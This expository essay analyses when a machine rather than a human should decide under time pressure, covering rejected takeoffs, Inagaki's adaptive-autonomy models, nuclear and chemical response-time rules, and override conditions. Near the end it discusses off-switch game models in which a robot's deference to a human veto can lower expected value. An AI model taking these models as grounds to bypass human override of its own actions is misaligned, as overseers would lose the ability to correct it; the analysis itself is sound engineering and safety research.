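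Diagnosis can take much longer when the problem is not an engine failure. For a failed engine, the pilot compares the instruments and airspeed with a known rule, but there is no such rule for a burst tyre or strong vibration. Van Es found that about four in five of the late stops had a cause other than an engine. Simulator sessions mostly use engine failures, so a curve for F(w) from those sessions may be too optimistic for other emergencies. The crew's procedures can also add delay. At many airlines only the captain may reject a takeoff, so if the first officer is flying, the captain may first have to take over the controls.

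Van Es recommends that airlines introduce unannounced failures into regular simulator training and record how long pilots take to decide and react. This would be a cheap way to measure F(w) in many ordinary pilots, and it could cover tyre failures and vibration as well as engine failures. A designer of automated cars could use the same method with drivers who are busy with something else. The pilots' results cannot replace that trial, because airline pilots are trained for the task and are already watching the runway.

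### Minimum times in nuclear and chemical plants

The nuclear industry deals with uncertain response times through the 30-minute rule. The designer of a reactor may not normally "credit" any action by the operators, meaning assume that they will carry it out, in about the first half-hour of an accident, so automatic systems have to keep the plant safe until then. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from the British regulator ONR for its inspectors, applies the rule to "fast-acting faults", meaning those that typically need a response in less than 30 minutes.

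Operators may act sooner than the half hour in the rule, and usually should if they understand the situation. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, an earlier edition of the American standard set minimum intervals that a plant's design had to provide before its designers could count on operators to act. The standard warned against treating these intervals as actual response times in procedures or training. The industry chooses a w long enough that F(w) should be close to 1, and gives any job that must be done sooner to a machine.

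The regulators start counting at different moments, which matters most in plants with slow alarms. WENRA, the association of western European regulators, counts 30 minutes from the event that starts the accident, whereas Britain's ONR counts them from when the operators become aware of it. Suppose a pipe begins to leak and the first alarm comes six minutes later. Under WENRA's rule, the plant must stay safe without operator action until minute 30, which leaves the operators 24 minutes after the alarm. Under ONR's, it must do so until minute 36.

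Thirty minutes is a convention, which the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, presents as an example. Its guidance suggests at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant, where someone may have to walk to a valve. The designer must justify and validate both times for the particular reactor. WENRA allows a design to rely on operators acting sooner if the designer justifies it and the operators have clear written procedures that they regularly practise in a full simulator. ONR accepts that the period may have little value at simpler nuclear facilities, where there are fewer faults to tell apart, but the operating company must argue for the exception.

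ONR applies the 30 minutes to accidents that the plant's design must withstand. When analysts estimate the overall probability of an accident, they should instead use their best estimate of how long the operators would take. A pessimistic response time could make the operators look less useful than they are and distort a comparison between designs. For each action that a company wants to credit, ONR expects two separate figures. Engineers calculate the time available by modelling the fault, and specialists find the time required by analysing the task, simulating it or watching people do it.

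The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered a similar rule and decided against it. Its *Item B-17* records the review, which opened in 1978, when existing plants still relied on operators to respond to certain faults. The staff assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. On those assumptions, automating an early action would make failure 100 times less likely, but automating a later one would make it only 10 times less likely. The staff estimated that new criteria would cost $72 million and admitted that a more detailed analysis might change their estimate of value for money by a factor of 10 to 100.

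The commission closed the matter in 2000 without any new requirement. By then the plants had better training, their own simulators and emergency procedures based on symptoms, which tell operators how to respond to instrument readings before they have identified the fault. These procedures reduce the time a person needs by removing part of the diagnosis. The current American industry standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed in October 2024), covers how to identify, calculate, validate and document the time limits for manual actions.

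How operators and machines divide an emergency procedure also affects how long it takes. Inagaki describes a computer simulation in which he and two colleagues compared levels 5, 6 and 7 of the automation scale for responding to a burst tube in a reactor's steam generator. Expected time was shortest at level 6, which allows a limited time for a veto, and mental workload was lowest at level 7, which allows no veto. However, expected time is an average, so the design with the shortest expected time may not be the one most likely to finish before a deadline.

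In the chemical and other process industries, engineers start from the process safety time, which is the time between a fault and the resulting hazardous event if neither a person nor a machine intervenes. Suppose the cooling fails on a chemical reactor, which would burst 20 minutes later. The temperature alarm sounds after 6 minutes, the emergency valve takes 1 minute to open, and the coolant then takes 3 minutes to cool the reactor enough. That leaves the operator 10 minutes to respond. If the company requires more time than that before it will rely on an operator, the valve has to open automatically.

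The designer could also set the alarm to sound at a lower temperature. If it then sounded after 3 minutes, the operator would have 13 minutes. But a more sensitive alarm produces more false alarms, so the operator might spend some of the extra time checking whether this one is real.

### What a machine can gain by waiting

A machine's speed also lets it decide later. Suppose an engine sensor first shows a fault three seconds before V1. A pilot who needs two seconds to respond has to rely on what the instruments show in the first second. A machine that needs 0.2 seconds can collect readings for 2.8 seconds and still act in time.

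If each reading has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a majority vote is much more reliable than one reading. With five readings, the majority is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong. The probability is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or about 0.9%. The first term covers the ten ways in which exactly three readings can be wrong, the second covers the five ways for four, and the last covers all five.

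| Independent readings | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% |
| 7 | 0.3% |

If the first three of the five readings agree, the machine can act at once, because the last two cannot change the result. With these error rates, that would happen 73% of the time.

Real readings are seldom independent. Five readings from one sensor with a damaged wire will probably all be wrong, and readings taken a hundredth of a second apart may be almost the same measurement. Suppose that each reading is still wrong 10% of the time, but that in half of those cases a shared cause makes all five wrong. The chance of a wrong majority is then 5.1%, nearly six times the figure for independent readings. Taking more readings cannot bring it below 5%, because the shared cause would make those wrong too. Adding a different kind of sensor may help more, such as one that measures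 thrust where the first measures vibration, provided that the same event cannot make both wrong. An engineer who wants to claim the 0.9% therefore has to show that the errors are independent, preferably with records of past failures.

People also wait for better evidence, but they can't wait as long. In one accident in the FAA's guide, the crew noticed a vibration at 120 knots, and the captain decided to stop when it grew stronger. Between four and eight seconds passed before the stop began, just after V1. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 35 knots and finished with its nose in a swamp. Two tyres had failed. Waiting gave the captain stronger evidence that something was wrong, but it also used up the runway he needed to stop safely.

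A machine can wait longer than a pilot can, but it must still decide before V1 with whatever evidence it has. Waiting uses up time that the pilot might need to object. If the machine collects readings until 0.2 seconds before V1 and only then announces that it will stop, the pilot has no practical chance to veto it. The machine could instead announce a possible stop at the first bad reading, but the pilot would then have to judge the same weak evidence that the machine was waiting to improve.

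## Calculating when the machine should make the decision

A pilot may judge an alert better than a machine that always acts in time, but still act too late. To choose between them, a designer has to combine the quality of each one's decisions with the chance that they come in time.

### A simple condition

The condition in this part is a simplified illustration and does not come from Inagaki's papers. Let L_M be the machine's expected loss, including the loss from its mistakes. L_H is the expected loss of a person who responds in time, again including mistakes, and L_late is the loss when the person responds too late. F is the probability that the person responds in time. The machine should decide when

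L_M < F × L_H + (1 − F) × L_late

Suppose L_late is 100, L_H is 5 and L_M is 15, so the machine's loss is three times that of a person who responds in time. If 80% of people respond in time, a person's expected loss is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24. This is more than the machine's 15, so the machine should decide despite its poorer judgement. The machine is better whenever F is below (100 − 15) / (100 − 5), or about 89.5%.

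The same condition can also take this form:

(1 − F) × (L_late − L_H) > L_M − L_H

The left side is the loss from the person sometimes deciding too late, and the right side is the loss from the machine's poorer judgment. In the table, one input changes at a time.

| Change | The machine is better when F is below |
|---|---|
| None | 89.5% |
| L_late falls from 100 to 50 | 77.8% |
| L_late rises from 100 to 1,000 | 99.0% |
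| L_M falls from 15 to 10 | 94.7% |
| L_M rises from 15 to 50 | 52.6% |
| L_H falls from 5 to 1 | 85.9% |
| L_H rises from 5 to 10 | 94.4% |

Even if the person's judgement improved enough for L_H to fall to 1, the threshold would drop by less than four percentage points, because most of the person's expected loss comes from being late.

If the machine decides as well as a person who responds in time, it should decide whenever the person might be late. A crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 comes close to this case. The pilot of a Boeing 757 responded at once to a ground warning by pulling up and applying full thrust, but he left the speedbrakes extended, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, argues that the automation could reasonably have retracted the speedbrakes, since it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting them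 extended at full thrust. With so little risk of a wrong decision, a designer would not need an accurate figure for F.

L_late needs more care, because people who are late do different things. In the earlier table for speeds above V1, braking had a loss of 100 and continuing with a failed engine had a loss of 5. If half of the late pilots continue, L_late is 52.5 and the threshold falls to 78.9%. If nine in ten continue, L_late is 14.5, so a machine with a loss of 15 should never decide. Teaching pilots to continue after V1 might therefore do as much good as an automatic system.

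F depends on how much time is left, so the better decision-maker can change during a single takeoff. With the original losses and invented response rates, the comparison might look like this:

| Time left before V1 | F | Person's expected loss | Machine's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 99% | 6.0 | 15 |
| 6 seconds | 92% | 12.6 | 15 |
| 4 seconds | 80% | 24.0 | 15 |
| 2 seconds | 50% | 52.5 | 15 |

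The changeover comes about 5.6 seconds before V1, when an aircraft gaining 4 knots a second would be about 22 knots below V1. In the Qantas simulator study of 1970, between 51% and 83% of pilots responded within four seconds. With these losses, the machine should therefore decide if the engine fails four seconds before V1.

F can be hard to measure precisely enough. If 18 of 20 pilots in a trial respond in time, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. With 180 of 200, it runs from about 85% to 94%, which still includes the threshold. However, choosing the wrong decision-maker near the threshold does little harm, adding only about 4 units to the expected loss at either end of the narrower interval.

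A designer could also let the person respond first and have the machine act only if the person does not. With four seconds left, 80% of people would respond in time, with a loss of 5, and the machine would act in the other 20% of cases, with a loss of 15. The expected loss would be 7, which is lower than either could achieve alone. This works only if the machine still has time to act and can detect whether the person has already decided. During a takeoff, a pilot who has frozen and a pilot who has correctly dismissed a false alert both leave the throttles where they are. A machine that stopped the aircraft in both cases would override some correct decisions to continue.

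The condition settles only who should decide. Removing the person's power to override the machine requires a separate condition.

### Distrusted alarms in large plants

Inagaki studied industrial plants before he turned to takeoffs. *Situation-adaptive degree of automation for system safety* (Inagaki, 1993) analysed emergencies under supervisory control, in which computers run a process while a person sets the goals, monitors and intervenes. His probability model allowed for operators who distrust the alarms or misunderstand what is happening, and for changes in the process under different conditions. He proved that the degree of automation should vary with the situation and gave criteria for setting it.

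In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, Inagaki (1995) used the same three factors to study how to divide responsibility between a person and a computer. He concluded that engineers should not hold rigidly to the principle that a person must always be in control. He considered this consistent with human-centred automation, and in the 1993 paper he describes a variable degree of automation as indispensable to it.

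An operator's chance of handling a fault depends heavily on how fast the fault develops. Suppose an alarm is true, and an operator has a 90% chance of believing it, a 90% chance of then diagnosing the fault correctly and a 90% chance of then finishing the response in time. The operator succeeds 73% of the time. If the fault develops more slowly, the last probability rises, and the first two may rise as well. An operator who dismisses the alarm may see the temperature climb and reconsider, and one who makes the wrong diagnosis may notice that the instrument readings do not fit it. It could therefore be right to leave a slow leak to the operator but not a burst pipe, even in the same plant with the same alarms.

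### The takeoff model

Inagaki applied this approach to engine failures during takeoff in a series of papers from 1997 to 2000. The fullest, *Situation-adaptive autonomy for time-critical takeoff decisions* (2000), concludes that the decision should "neither be fully automated nor be left always to the pilot". It argues that authority should pass between the pilot and the machine according to the situation.

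The model begins when an engine-failure alert comes on. The alert may be true or false, and the pilot may believe it, dismiss it, or hesitate because they cannot tell whether it is true. Most models of alarms leave out hesitation. In Flying's *Rejected Takeoffs Reconsidered*, an airline pilot describes hesitating during a low-speed rejected takeoff out of a habit of diagnosing the problem first.

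Inagaki compares two policies for a pilot who hesitates after an alert. Under the trustful policy, the pilot assumes that the alert is true and the engine has failed, while under the distrustful policy, the pilot assumes that the alert is false and the engine is working. The policies apply only when the pilot hesitates, so a "distrustful" pilot who believes an alert still acts on it.

Wrong or late decisions can lead to three kinds of loss:

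- The pilot takes off when it was right to stop, and then has to dump fuel to reduce the aircraft's weight and make an emergency landing.
- The pilot stops when it was safe to continue.
- The pilot starts to stop above V1, and the aircraft overruns the runway.

Inagaki calculates the expected loss, given that an alert has come on, for an automated system, a trustful pilot and a distrustful pilot. He does this for four phases, which depend on when the alert comes:

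| When the alert comes | Order of expected losses, lowest first | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Distrustful pilot, trustful pilot, machine | Pilot |
| Near V1, but a pilot who does not hesitate can begin stopping in time | Distrustful pilot before trustful pilot; the machine's place varies | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when only the machine can begin stopping in time | Distrustful pilot before trustful pilot; the machine's place varies | Depends on the situation |
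| Almost at V1, when neither can begin stopping in time | Machine, distrustful pilot, trustful pilot | Machine |

Adjacent losses in an order may also be equal. In his 2003 account, Inagaki reduces the four phases to three regions. The pilot must have authority when the aircraft is far below V1. The computer must have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate because they cannot tell whether the engine is faulty. In the region between, the choice depends on the situation.

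Engineers could implement this with a rule that gives the machine authority when a particular event occurs, such as an alert in the last few seconds before V1. This is fairly simple for a takeoff, because the aircraft's speed normally keeps rising and there is normally no need to pass authority back and forth. In a car, conditions can worsen and improve repeatedly, so authority might switch often. Inagaki describes laboratory tests in which a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and people performed worse when the cycles were very short.

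### How the argument works

Inagaki's later summaries give the assumptions and results of the takeoff model but not its equations. The calculation here uses invented figures and reconstructs the argument from those summaries, so it may differ in detail from his proof.

Consider 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are true and 900 are false. Pilots respond to them as follows:

| Pilot's judgement | True alerts | False alerts |
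|---|---|---|
| Believes the alert | 80 | 90 |
| Dismisses it | 5 | 540 |
| Hesitates | 15 | 270 |

Suppose a wrong takeoff has a loss of 5 and an overrun has a loss of 100. An unnecessary stop has a loss of 1 at low speed and 4 near V1, where braking is harder on the aircraft. Correct decisions have no loss. Suppose also that the machine stops on every alert if it can begin before V1 and otherwise continues, and that pilots who believe an alert always brake, even when it is too late. The total losses are then:

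| When the alert comes | Machine | Trustful pilot | Distrustful pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 900 | 385 | 190 |
| Near V1, when a prompt pilot can stop in time | 3,600 | 28,885 | 460 |
| Almost at V1, when only the machine can | 3,600 | 45,525 | 17,100 |
| Almost at V1, when neither can | 0 | 45,500 | 17,000 |

Far below V1, the machine makes 900 unnecessary stops. A distrustful pilot makes only 90, but continues 20 takeoffs after an engine has failed, which adds a loss of 100. The pilot does better than the machine by recognising many of the false alerts.

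Near V1, the 285 pilots who hesitate become the main problem. If they decide to trust the alert, they start braking after V1 and overrun the runway. If they distrust it and continue, the worst result is an emergency landing for the 15 whose engines have failed. As long as an overrun is worse than an emergency landing, the distrustful policy is therefore at least as good as the trustful one, whatever the proportions.

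The machine's rank near V1 depends on how often the alert is true. If 950 of the 1,000 alerts were true and pilots judged them with the same accuracy, the machine would be a better choice than the distrustful pilot, because its loss would fall to 200 while the pilot's would rise to 970.

When only the machine can stop in time, how it ranks against the pilots depends on what pilots do after V1. In the table, it does much better than either pilot. But if only one in ten pilots who believed the alert went on to brake, a distrustful pilot's loss would fall from 17,100 to 2,160, below the machine's 3,600.

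When neither can stop in time, the machine simply continues. A distrustful pilot overruns on every alert he or she believes, and a trustful pilot also overruns after hesitating. If B is the number who believe, H the number who hesitate and L_over the loss from an overrun, the three losses are

0 ≤ B × L_over ≤ (B + H) × L_over

Since none of these quantities can be negative, the order holds whatever their values. In this reconstruction, the machine can have an advantage even over pilots who never hesitate, because some pilots will brake too late even though they believe the alert. Hesitation increases that advantage if the pilots follow the trustful policy.

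The ranking far below V1 is less certain because it depends on how serious a wrong takeoff is. Inagaki counts a wrong takeoff as an emergency landing, but its loss in the earlier low-speed table was 100, to allow for a crash. With a loss of 100 instead of 5, the total would be 860 for the trustful pilot, 900 for the machine and 2,090 for the distrustful pilot. The distrustful pilot would then be the worst choice, although the 2005 summary ranks that pilot first.

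There is still a good case for leaving the decision to the pilot at low speed. With ten seconds to spare, a pilot who hesitates can check the instruments again and still have time to stop, instead of having to decide at once whether to trust the alert. This would not apply on a runway so short that a long delay was dangerous even at low speed.

The model also assumes a crude machine that treats every alert as correct. Near V1, a machine that ignored all 1,000 alerts would continue 100 takeoffs with a failed engine, for a loss of 500, close to the distrustful pilot's 460. A machine that checked each alert against a second, independent sensor might do better. Some of the pilot's advantage in the model may therefore come from the machine's poor rule, which a designer could improve before giving the decision to a person.

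### Whether to trust other alarms

In *Trust and Intelligence for Human-Machine Symbiosis*, Inagaki (2001) compares the trustful and distrustful policies for three cockpit alarms and finds that trusting an alarm is not always safest when the pilot can't tell whether it is true.

The pilot should trust a "pull up" warning that the aircraft is approaching the ground, because an unnecessary climb wastes fuel and time, but ignoring a true warning could lead to a crash. The pilot should distrust an engine-failure alert during takeoff and continue, because a pilot who hesitates may not start to stop the aircraft until after V1. Inagaki notes that airlines already followed both policies.

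He was less certain about TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. Leaving the assigned route in crowded airspace can create new conflicts, so he concluded that trusting the alarm was not necessarily best and called for more study. A year later, two aircraft with TCAS collided over southern Germany. One crew descended as its system advised, and the other descended even though its system had told it to climb. In 2005 Inagaki stressed the danger of disregarding this advice, because the two systems coordinate their instructions. A pilot who rejects one instruction may fly into the path assigned to the other aircraft, a danger that a calculation for one aircraft alone would miss.

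### What the pilot's display should say

In a second result from the takeoff papers, Inagaki proved that the message pilots see has to change if they are to keep authority throughout the takeoff. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" only below V1, so the pilot has to interpret it before acting. Inagaki proposed showing "Go" or "Abort" instead.

With this display, the machine and both kinds of pilot have equal expected losses when neither can stop in time. The reason is clearest for a pilot who sees "Go" and hesitates. Continuing is right if the alert is correct, and also if it is false, because then the engine is working. The pilot therefore does not have to decide whether the engine has failed. With an "Engine failure" message, the same doubt could lead one pilot to continue and another to brake.

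Despite this result, the machine has an advantage when it can begin stopping before V1 and the pilot cannot. An "Abort" message then comes too late to help and may encourage the pilot to begin stopping after V1. The display would have to switch to "Go" early enough to allow for the pilot's response time. If the pilot needed two seconds and the aircraft gained 4 knots a second, the display would have to switch 8 knots below V1. Some pilots would then continue after an engine failure that a machine could have stopped for.

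A "Go" or "Abort" message also moves part of the decision to the machine, even though the pilot still controls the throttles. The machine needs the aircraft's speed and the correct V1, and its engine sensor can still be wrong. A pilot with one second left has almost no chance to check the message, so a false "Abort" may cause the same unnecessary stop as a fully automatic system would. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) found in simulator work that the "Go" and "Abort" messages were more effective than the conventional message.

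### If the machine misjudges the speed

Just before V1, the machine's advantage depends on correctly detecting when it is too late to stop. If its speed reading is 4 knots too low, an aircraft gaining 4 knots a second could be a second past V1 before the machine stops treating a stop as safe. In the earlier runway example, a one-second delay used 130 metres that the aircraft did not have. If the reading is 4 knots too high, the machine may continue the takeoff when it could have stopped, which so close to V1 would usually mean an emergency landing. The designer can allow for this difference in consequences by setting the machine's V1 a few knots below the actual V1.

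Errors like these change the final row of the reconstruction. If the machine wrongly braked on a share e of alerts, its loss would be 100 × e per alert instead of zero. It would still do better than the distrustful pilot if e were below 17%. But if only 1% of pilots would brake too late, e would have to be below 1% for the machine to do better. Some errors would affect both the pilot and the machine. If the crew calculates V1 from the wrong weight, both may follow a false limit, and passing authority between them will not help.

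Speed alone can also be a poor guide to how much time remains. In *Markov Decision Process Framework for Flight Safety Assessment and Management*, Balachandran and Atkins model takeoffs using both the aircraft's speed and its position on the runway. They identify combinations of the two from which neither a pilot nor a machine could stop on the runway or take off safely after an engine failure. An aircraft that accelerates too slowly can reach one of these combinations while still below V1.

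Balachandran and Atkins therefore calculate the minimum thrust that keeps an aircraft out of this region. This implies that the boundaries of Inagaki's regions should depend on the runway remaining as well as on speed. A machine might need to warn of slow acceleration, or take control, at a speed where Inagaki would leave an engine-failure decision to the pilot. Balachandran and Atkins's model assumes that the sensors and other aircraft systems work normally, so it does not address false data either.

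### If the machine misjudges the kind of danger

Inagaki's rankings of expected loss cover only true and false engine-failure alerts, but other damage can produce similar symptoms. Suppose a proportion c of the alerts near V1 come from damage that leaves the aircraft unable to fly. In those cases, using the earlier figures, the loss is 1,000 for continuing and 100 for stopping above V1. A machine that always continues therefore has an average loss of 1,000 × c per alert. A distrustful pilot who recognises all these cases, but otherwise behaves as in the reconstruction, has an average loss of 17 on the other alerts. The pilot becomes the better choice once c exceeds about 1.9%. If better training had already cut the pilot's average loss on those other alerts to 1, the threshold would be only about 0.11%, or one alert in 900.

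No pilot would recognise every such case within a second, so these percentages are too favourable to the pilot. They still show that, to justify the machine's authority near V1, a designer needs estimates of how often an aircraft is unable to fly and how reliably pilots can tell, as well as engine-failure data.

A later model by Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, allows for a computer that misreads the situation, this time in a car. The car ahead may brake hard, and the computer has to judge both whether the situation is dangerous and whether the driver is already braking. If it detects danger and no braking, it can either warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. The chances of preventing a crash are

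- with a warning: P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer recognises that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)
- with automatic braking: the same product without the last term.

If the three probabilities are 95%, 99% and 70%, a warning prevents 66% of crashes and automatic braking prevents 94%. Automatic braking never does worse than a warning on this measure, because it does not depend on the driver's response. Both formulas assume that the computer's two judgements fail independently.

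The computer will also sometimes detect danger when there is none. This happens equally often under both designs, but a false warning mainly annoys the driver, while sudden braking may cause the car behind to hit the vehicle. Inagaki and Sheridan describe this difference but do not quantify the losses. Suppose a crash is 100 times as bad as an episode of unnecessary braking, and false warnings do no harm. In the example, automatic braking prevents 28 more crashes in every 100 emergencies, so it is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than about 28 episodes of unnecessary braking for each real emergency. Since drivers spend far more time in safe traffic than in emergencies, even a very low false-alarm rate could cause more episodes than that.

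### If the pilot comes to rely on the machine

The simple condition treats F as fixed, but people may respond differently once a machine has taken over part of their job. According to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026), Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, criticised designs in which automation "grabs the controls" and people become passive overseers. She argued that people are bad at monitoring for rare failures and called for people and machines to share responsibility as teams.

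Her criticism applies most directly to the part of the takeoff where the pilot still has authority. Suppose 95% of pilots would respond in time without the automatic system, but only 80% would once they had grown used to it. With the losses in the simple condition, a pilot's expected loss in that part of the takeoff would rise from 9.75 to 24. A system that helped in the last few seconds could therefore do more harm earlier in the takeoff. A designer should measure F after pilots have had time to get used to the automation.

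In the 2005 lecture, Inagaki responds to concerns about human authority by arguing that automation may act in an emergency without an explicit instruction if the operator has already approved such life-saving actions. This gives the operator a part in the decision but does not keep the operator alert during the takeoff.

### Whether the losses fit on one scale

An expected loss adds up fuel, delays, damaged tyres and deaths. Some people will reject any common scale for these, and those who accept one may disagree about how much weight each should get. This affects some of Inagaki's results less than others. When neither the pilot nor the machine can stop before V1, the machine has the lowest expected loss for any positive value of an overrun, so people who disagree about that value can still agree on how to rank the options. If the aircraft might be unable to fly, they have to compare an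 overrun with a crash after takeoff. Both can kill people, so they are easier to put on one scale than deaths and delays.

In the middle region, the exchange rate can determine whether the machine or the pilot does better. In the example with 950 true alerts, the machine had a loss of 200 and the distrustful pilot 970, with each unnecessary high-speed stop counted as a loss of 4. If that figure rose above about 21, the pilot would be the better choice. An airline that counted only repairs and delays might choose the lower figure, while a regulator that also considered passengers injured in a hard stop might choose the higher one.

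Balachandran and Atkins also put different kinds of harm on one scale. They give each unsafe condition an adjustable weight and add a penalty for switching control unnecessarily, since frequent switching could confuse the pilot. They suggest learning the weights from accident data and investigators' recommendations. Accident data can show how often an overrun injures people, but not how many unnecessary stops a regulator should accept to prevent one overrun. A designer can at least calculate the value at which the choice changes and ask the regulator which side of that value is acceptable.

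## Deciding whether the operator may override the machine

A machine that decides first will sometimes be wrong, and the pilot may notice in time to cancel its action. Comparing the machine with a person who decides in its place shows whether the machine should decide, but not whether the person may override it. For that, a designer has to compare the machine alone with the machine plus a person who can cancel its actions.

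Suppose the machine's expected loss is 15 and the person's is 24, so the machine should decide. If operators had an override, and correcting the machine's errors cut the expected loss by 4 while cancelling its correct actions added 1, the loss would fall to 12 and the designer should keep the override. If the corrections cut the loss by 1 and the cancellations added 4, it would rise to 18, and the machine would do better alone.

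Operators may also have time to reverse a safety action that they would be too slow to start. A computer in a chemical plant may have to open a cooling valve within seconds in an emergency, but if it opens the valve by mistake, the operators may have ten minutes to close it before the cold spoils the batch.

### The override condition

The condition here is another simplified illustration that does not come from Inagaki's papers. It applies once the machine has acted, and it uses five quantities:

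- q is the chance that the machine's action is wrong.
- r is the chance that the operator corrects a wrong action in time.
- s is the chance that the operator cancels a correct action.
- G is the loss that the operator avoids by correcting a wrong action.
- H is the extra loss that the operator causes by cancelling a correct one.

On average, the override saves q × r × G and costs (1 − q) × s × H. The designer should therefore remove it when

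q × r × G < (1 − q) × s × H

Suppose the machine is wrong 1% of the time, operators correct 30% of its errors, and G equals H. In 100,000 actions, the machine would make 1,000 errors and operators would correct 300 of them. If they also cancelled 300 of the 99,000 correct actions, the override would do as much harm as good, so the break-even value of s is about 0.3%. In the table, one input changes at a time.

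| Change | Remove the override if s is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30% |
| q rises from 1% to 10% | 3.3% |
| q falls from 1% to 0.1% | 0.03% |
| r rises from 30% to 90% | 0.91% |
| r falls from 30% to 5% | 0.05% |
| G is ten times H | 3.0% |
| H is ten times G | 0.03% |

Allowing an override can do more harm than good even when the machine is often wrong. In the earlier example of a takeoff at low speed, about half of the engine-failure alarms were false, so a machine that stopped on every alarm would have a q of about 50%. Cancelling an unnecessary stop reduces the loss by at most 1 unit, but cancelling a necessary one increases it by 99. Even if pilots cancelled 90% of the unnecessary stops, the override would do net harm if they also cancelled more than 0.9% of the necessary ones.

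The condition also refines the earlier threshold of 1.9%. A distrustful pilot did better than a machine that always continued if the aircraft was unable to fly in more than 1.9% of alerts, assuming that pilots recognised every such case. If they recognised only 30% of them, the threshold would be 5.9%.

If operators cancel correct and incorrect actions equally often, r equals s. Their override then reduces the expected loss only if q × G is greater than (1 − q) × H, in which case the machine should not have acted. If the machine acts only when acting lowers the expected loss, an override is useful only if operators can tell the machine's errors from its correct actions.

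Designers have to measure r on the machine's own errors. If one broken sensor feeds both the machine and the operator's display, an operator who usually spots false alarms may believe the false alarm it causes. A very small s is also hard to verify. A formula in Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) implies that showing with 95% confidence that s is below 0.3% would take about 1,000 correct interventions with no wrong cancellations.

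### When the operator has extra information

Researchers in artificial intelligence study a similar problem with the off-switch game, a mathematical model of a robot and a person who can turn it off. In the version by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce an action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. Suppose the action is worth H if it is right and −G if it is wrong, and doing nothing is worth zero. The expected values are then

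- with a veto: (1 − q) × (1 − s) × H − q × (1 − r) × G
- without a veto: (1 − q) × H − q × G

Subtracting the second line from the first gives q × r × G − (1 − q) × s × H, which is the override condition again.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a veto never does harm if the person always chooses correctly, which here means that r is 1 and s is 0. A veto can do harm when the person makes mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

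Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give an exact limit for one version of the game. The robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how prone the person is to error. The robot should wait for the person when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

If σ is 10 and β is 5, waiting is worthwhile as long as the expected value is between −10 and 10. If β doubles, the range shrinks to between −5 and 5.

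In this model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With a β of 5, the person would wrongly stop 12% of actions worth 10 but 2% of actions worth 20. That may be realistic for someone with time to think, but a pilot can miss a deadline however much is at stake. The game also leaves out any harm caused by waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that people may not be able to process data fast enough, and gives millisecond share trading as an example.

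The person and the machine may each have information the other lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) describes an assistant that writes code to delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which system its code is for. Running code for the old system on the new one does little harm, but running code for the new system on the old one crashes the computer. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks first, and 1.75 if it runs code for the old system immediately and asks only about code for the new one.

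Garber and colleagues also prove that if one party has no useful information that the other lacks, leaving it out of the decision loses nothing. The proof assumes that both sides choose perfectly, but it suggests a practical check for designers, which is to list what the operator might know that the machine does not. A pilot who sees only the engine readings that the machine already uses adds little, but one who can feel that the aircraft will not fly may add a great deal.

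### Warning the driver or braking automatically

Inagaki and Sheridan's 2012 model covers two kinds of driver error: failing to do something necessary and doing something dangerous. In their braking example, the computer assesses the traffic before it checks the driver. The earlier comparison of a warning with automatic braking included only the crashes prevented, but the full model also covers two situations in which the driver needs no help.

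Let d be the chance that the computer recognises a real danger and f the chance that it sees danger in safe traffic. Let n be the chance that it recognises that a driver is not braking, and m the chance that it overlooks a driver who is. Finally, w is the chance that the driver responds properly to a warning. The probabilities are:

| True situation | Outcome | With a warning | With automatic braking |
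|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, driver not braking | Crash prevented | d × n × w | d × n |
| Danger, driver already braking | Unnecessary help | d × m | d × m |
| Safe, driver not braking | False intervention | f × n | f × n |

Suppose a million traffic situations include 100 dangers in which the driver fails to brake and 900 in which the driver brakes. The other 999,000 are safe. If d is 95%, n is 99%, w is 70%, m is 1% and f is 0.1%, the results are:

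| | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 66 | 94 |
| Unnecessary help | 9 | 9 |
| False interventions | 989 | 989 |

Unnecessary help does little harm here, because a driver who is already braking may only feel the car slow a little harder than expected. With the same losses as before (100 for a crash, 1 for a false braking and nothing for a false warning), automatic braking prevents about 2,800 units of loss and adds 989. It remains better until f reaches about 0.29%.

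The value of w has to be estimated from data on drivers who have already failed to brake, because attentive drivers in a trial would probably respond more often.

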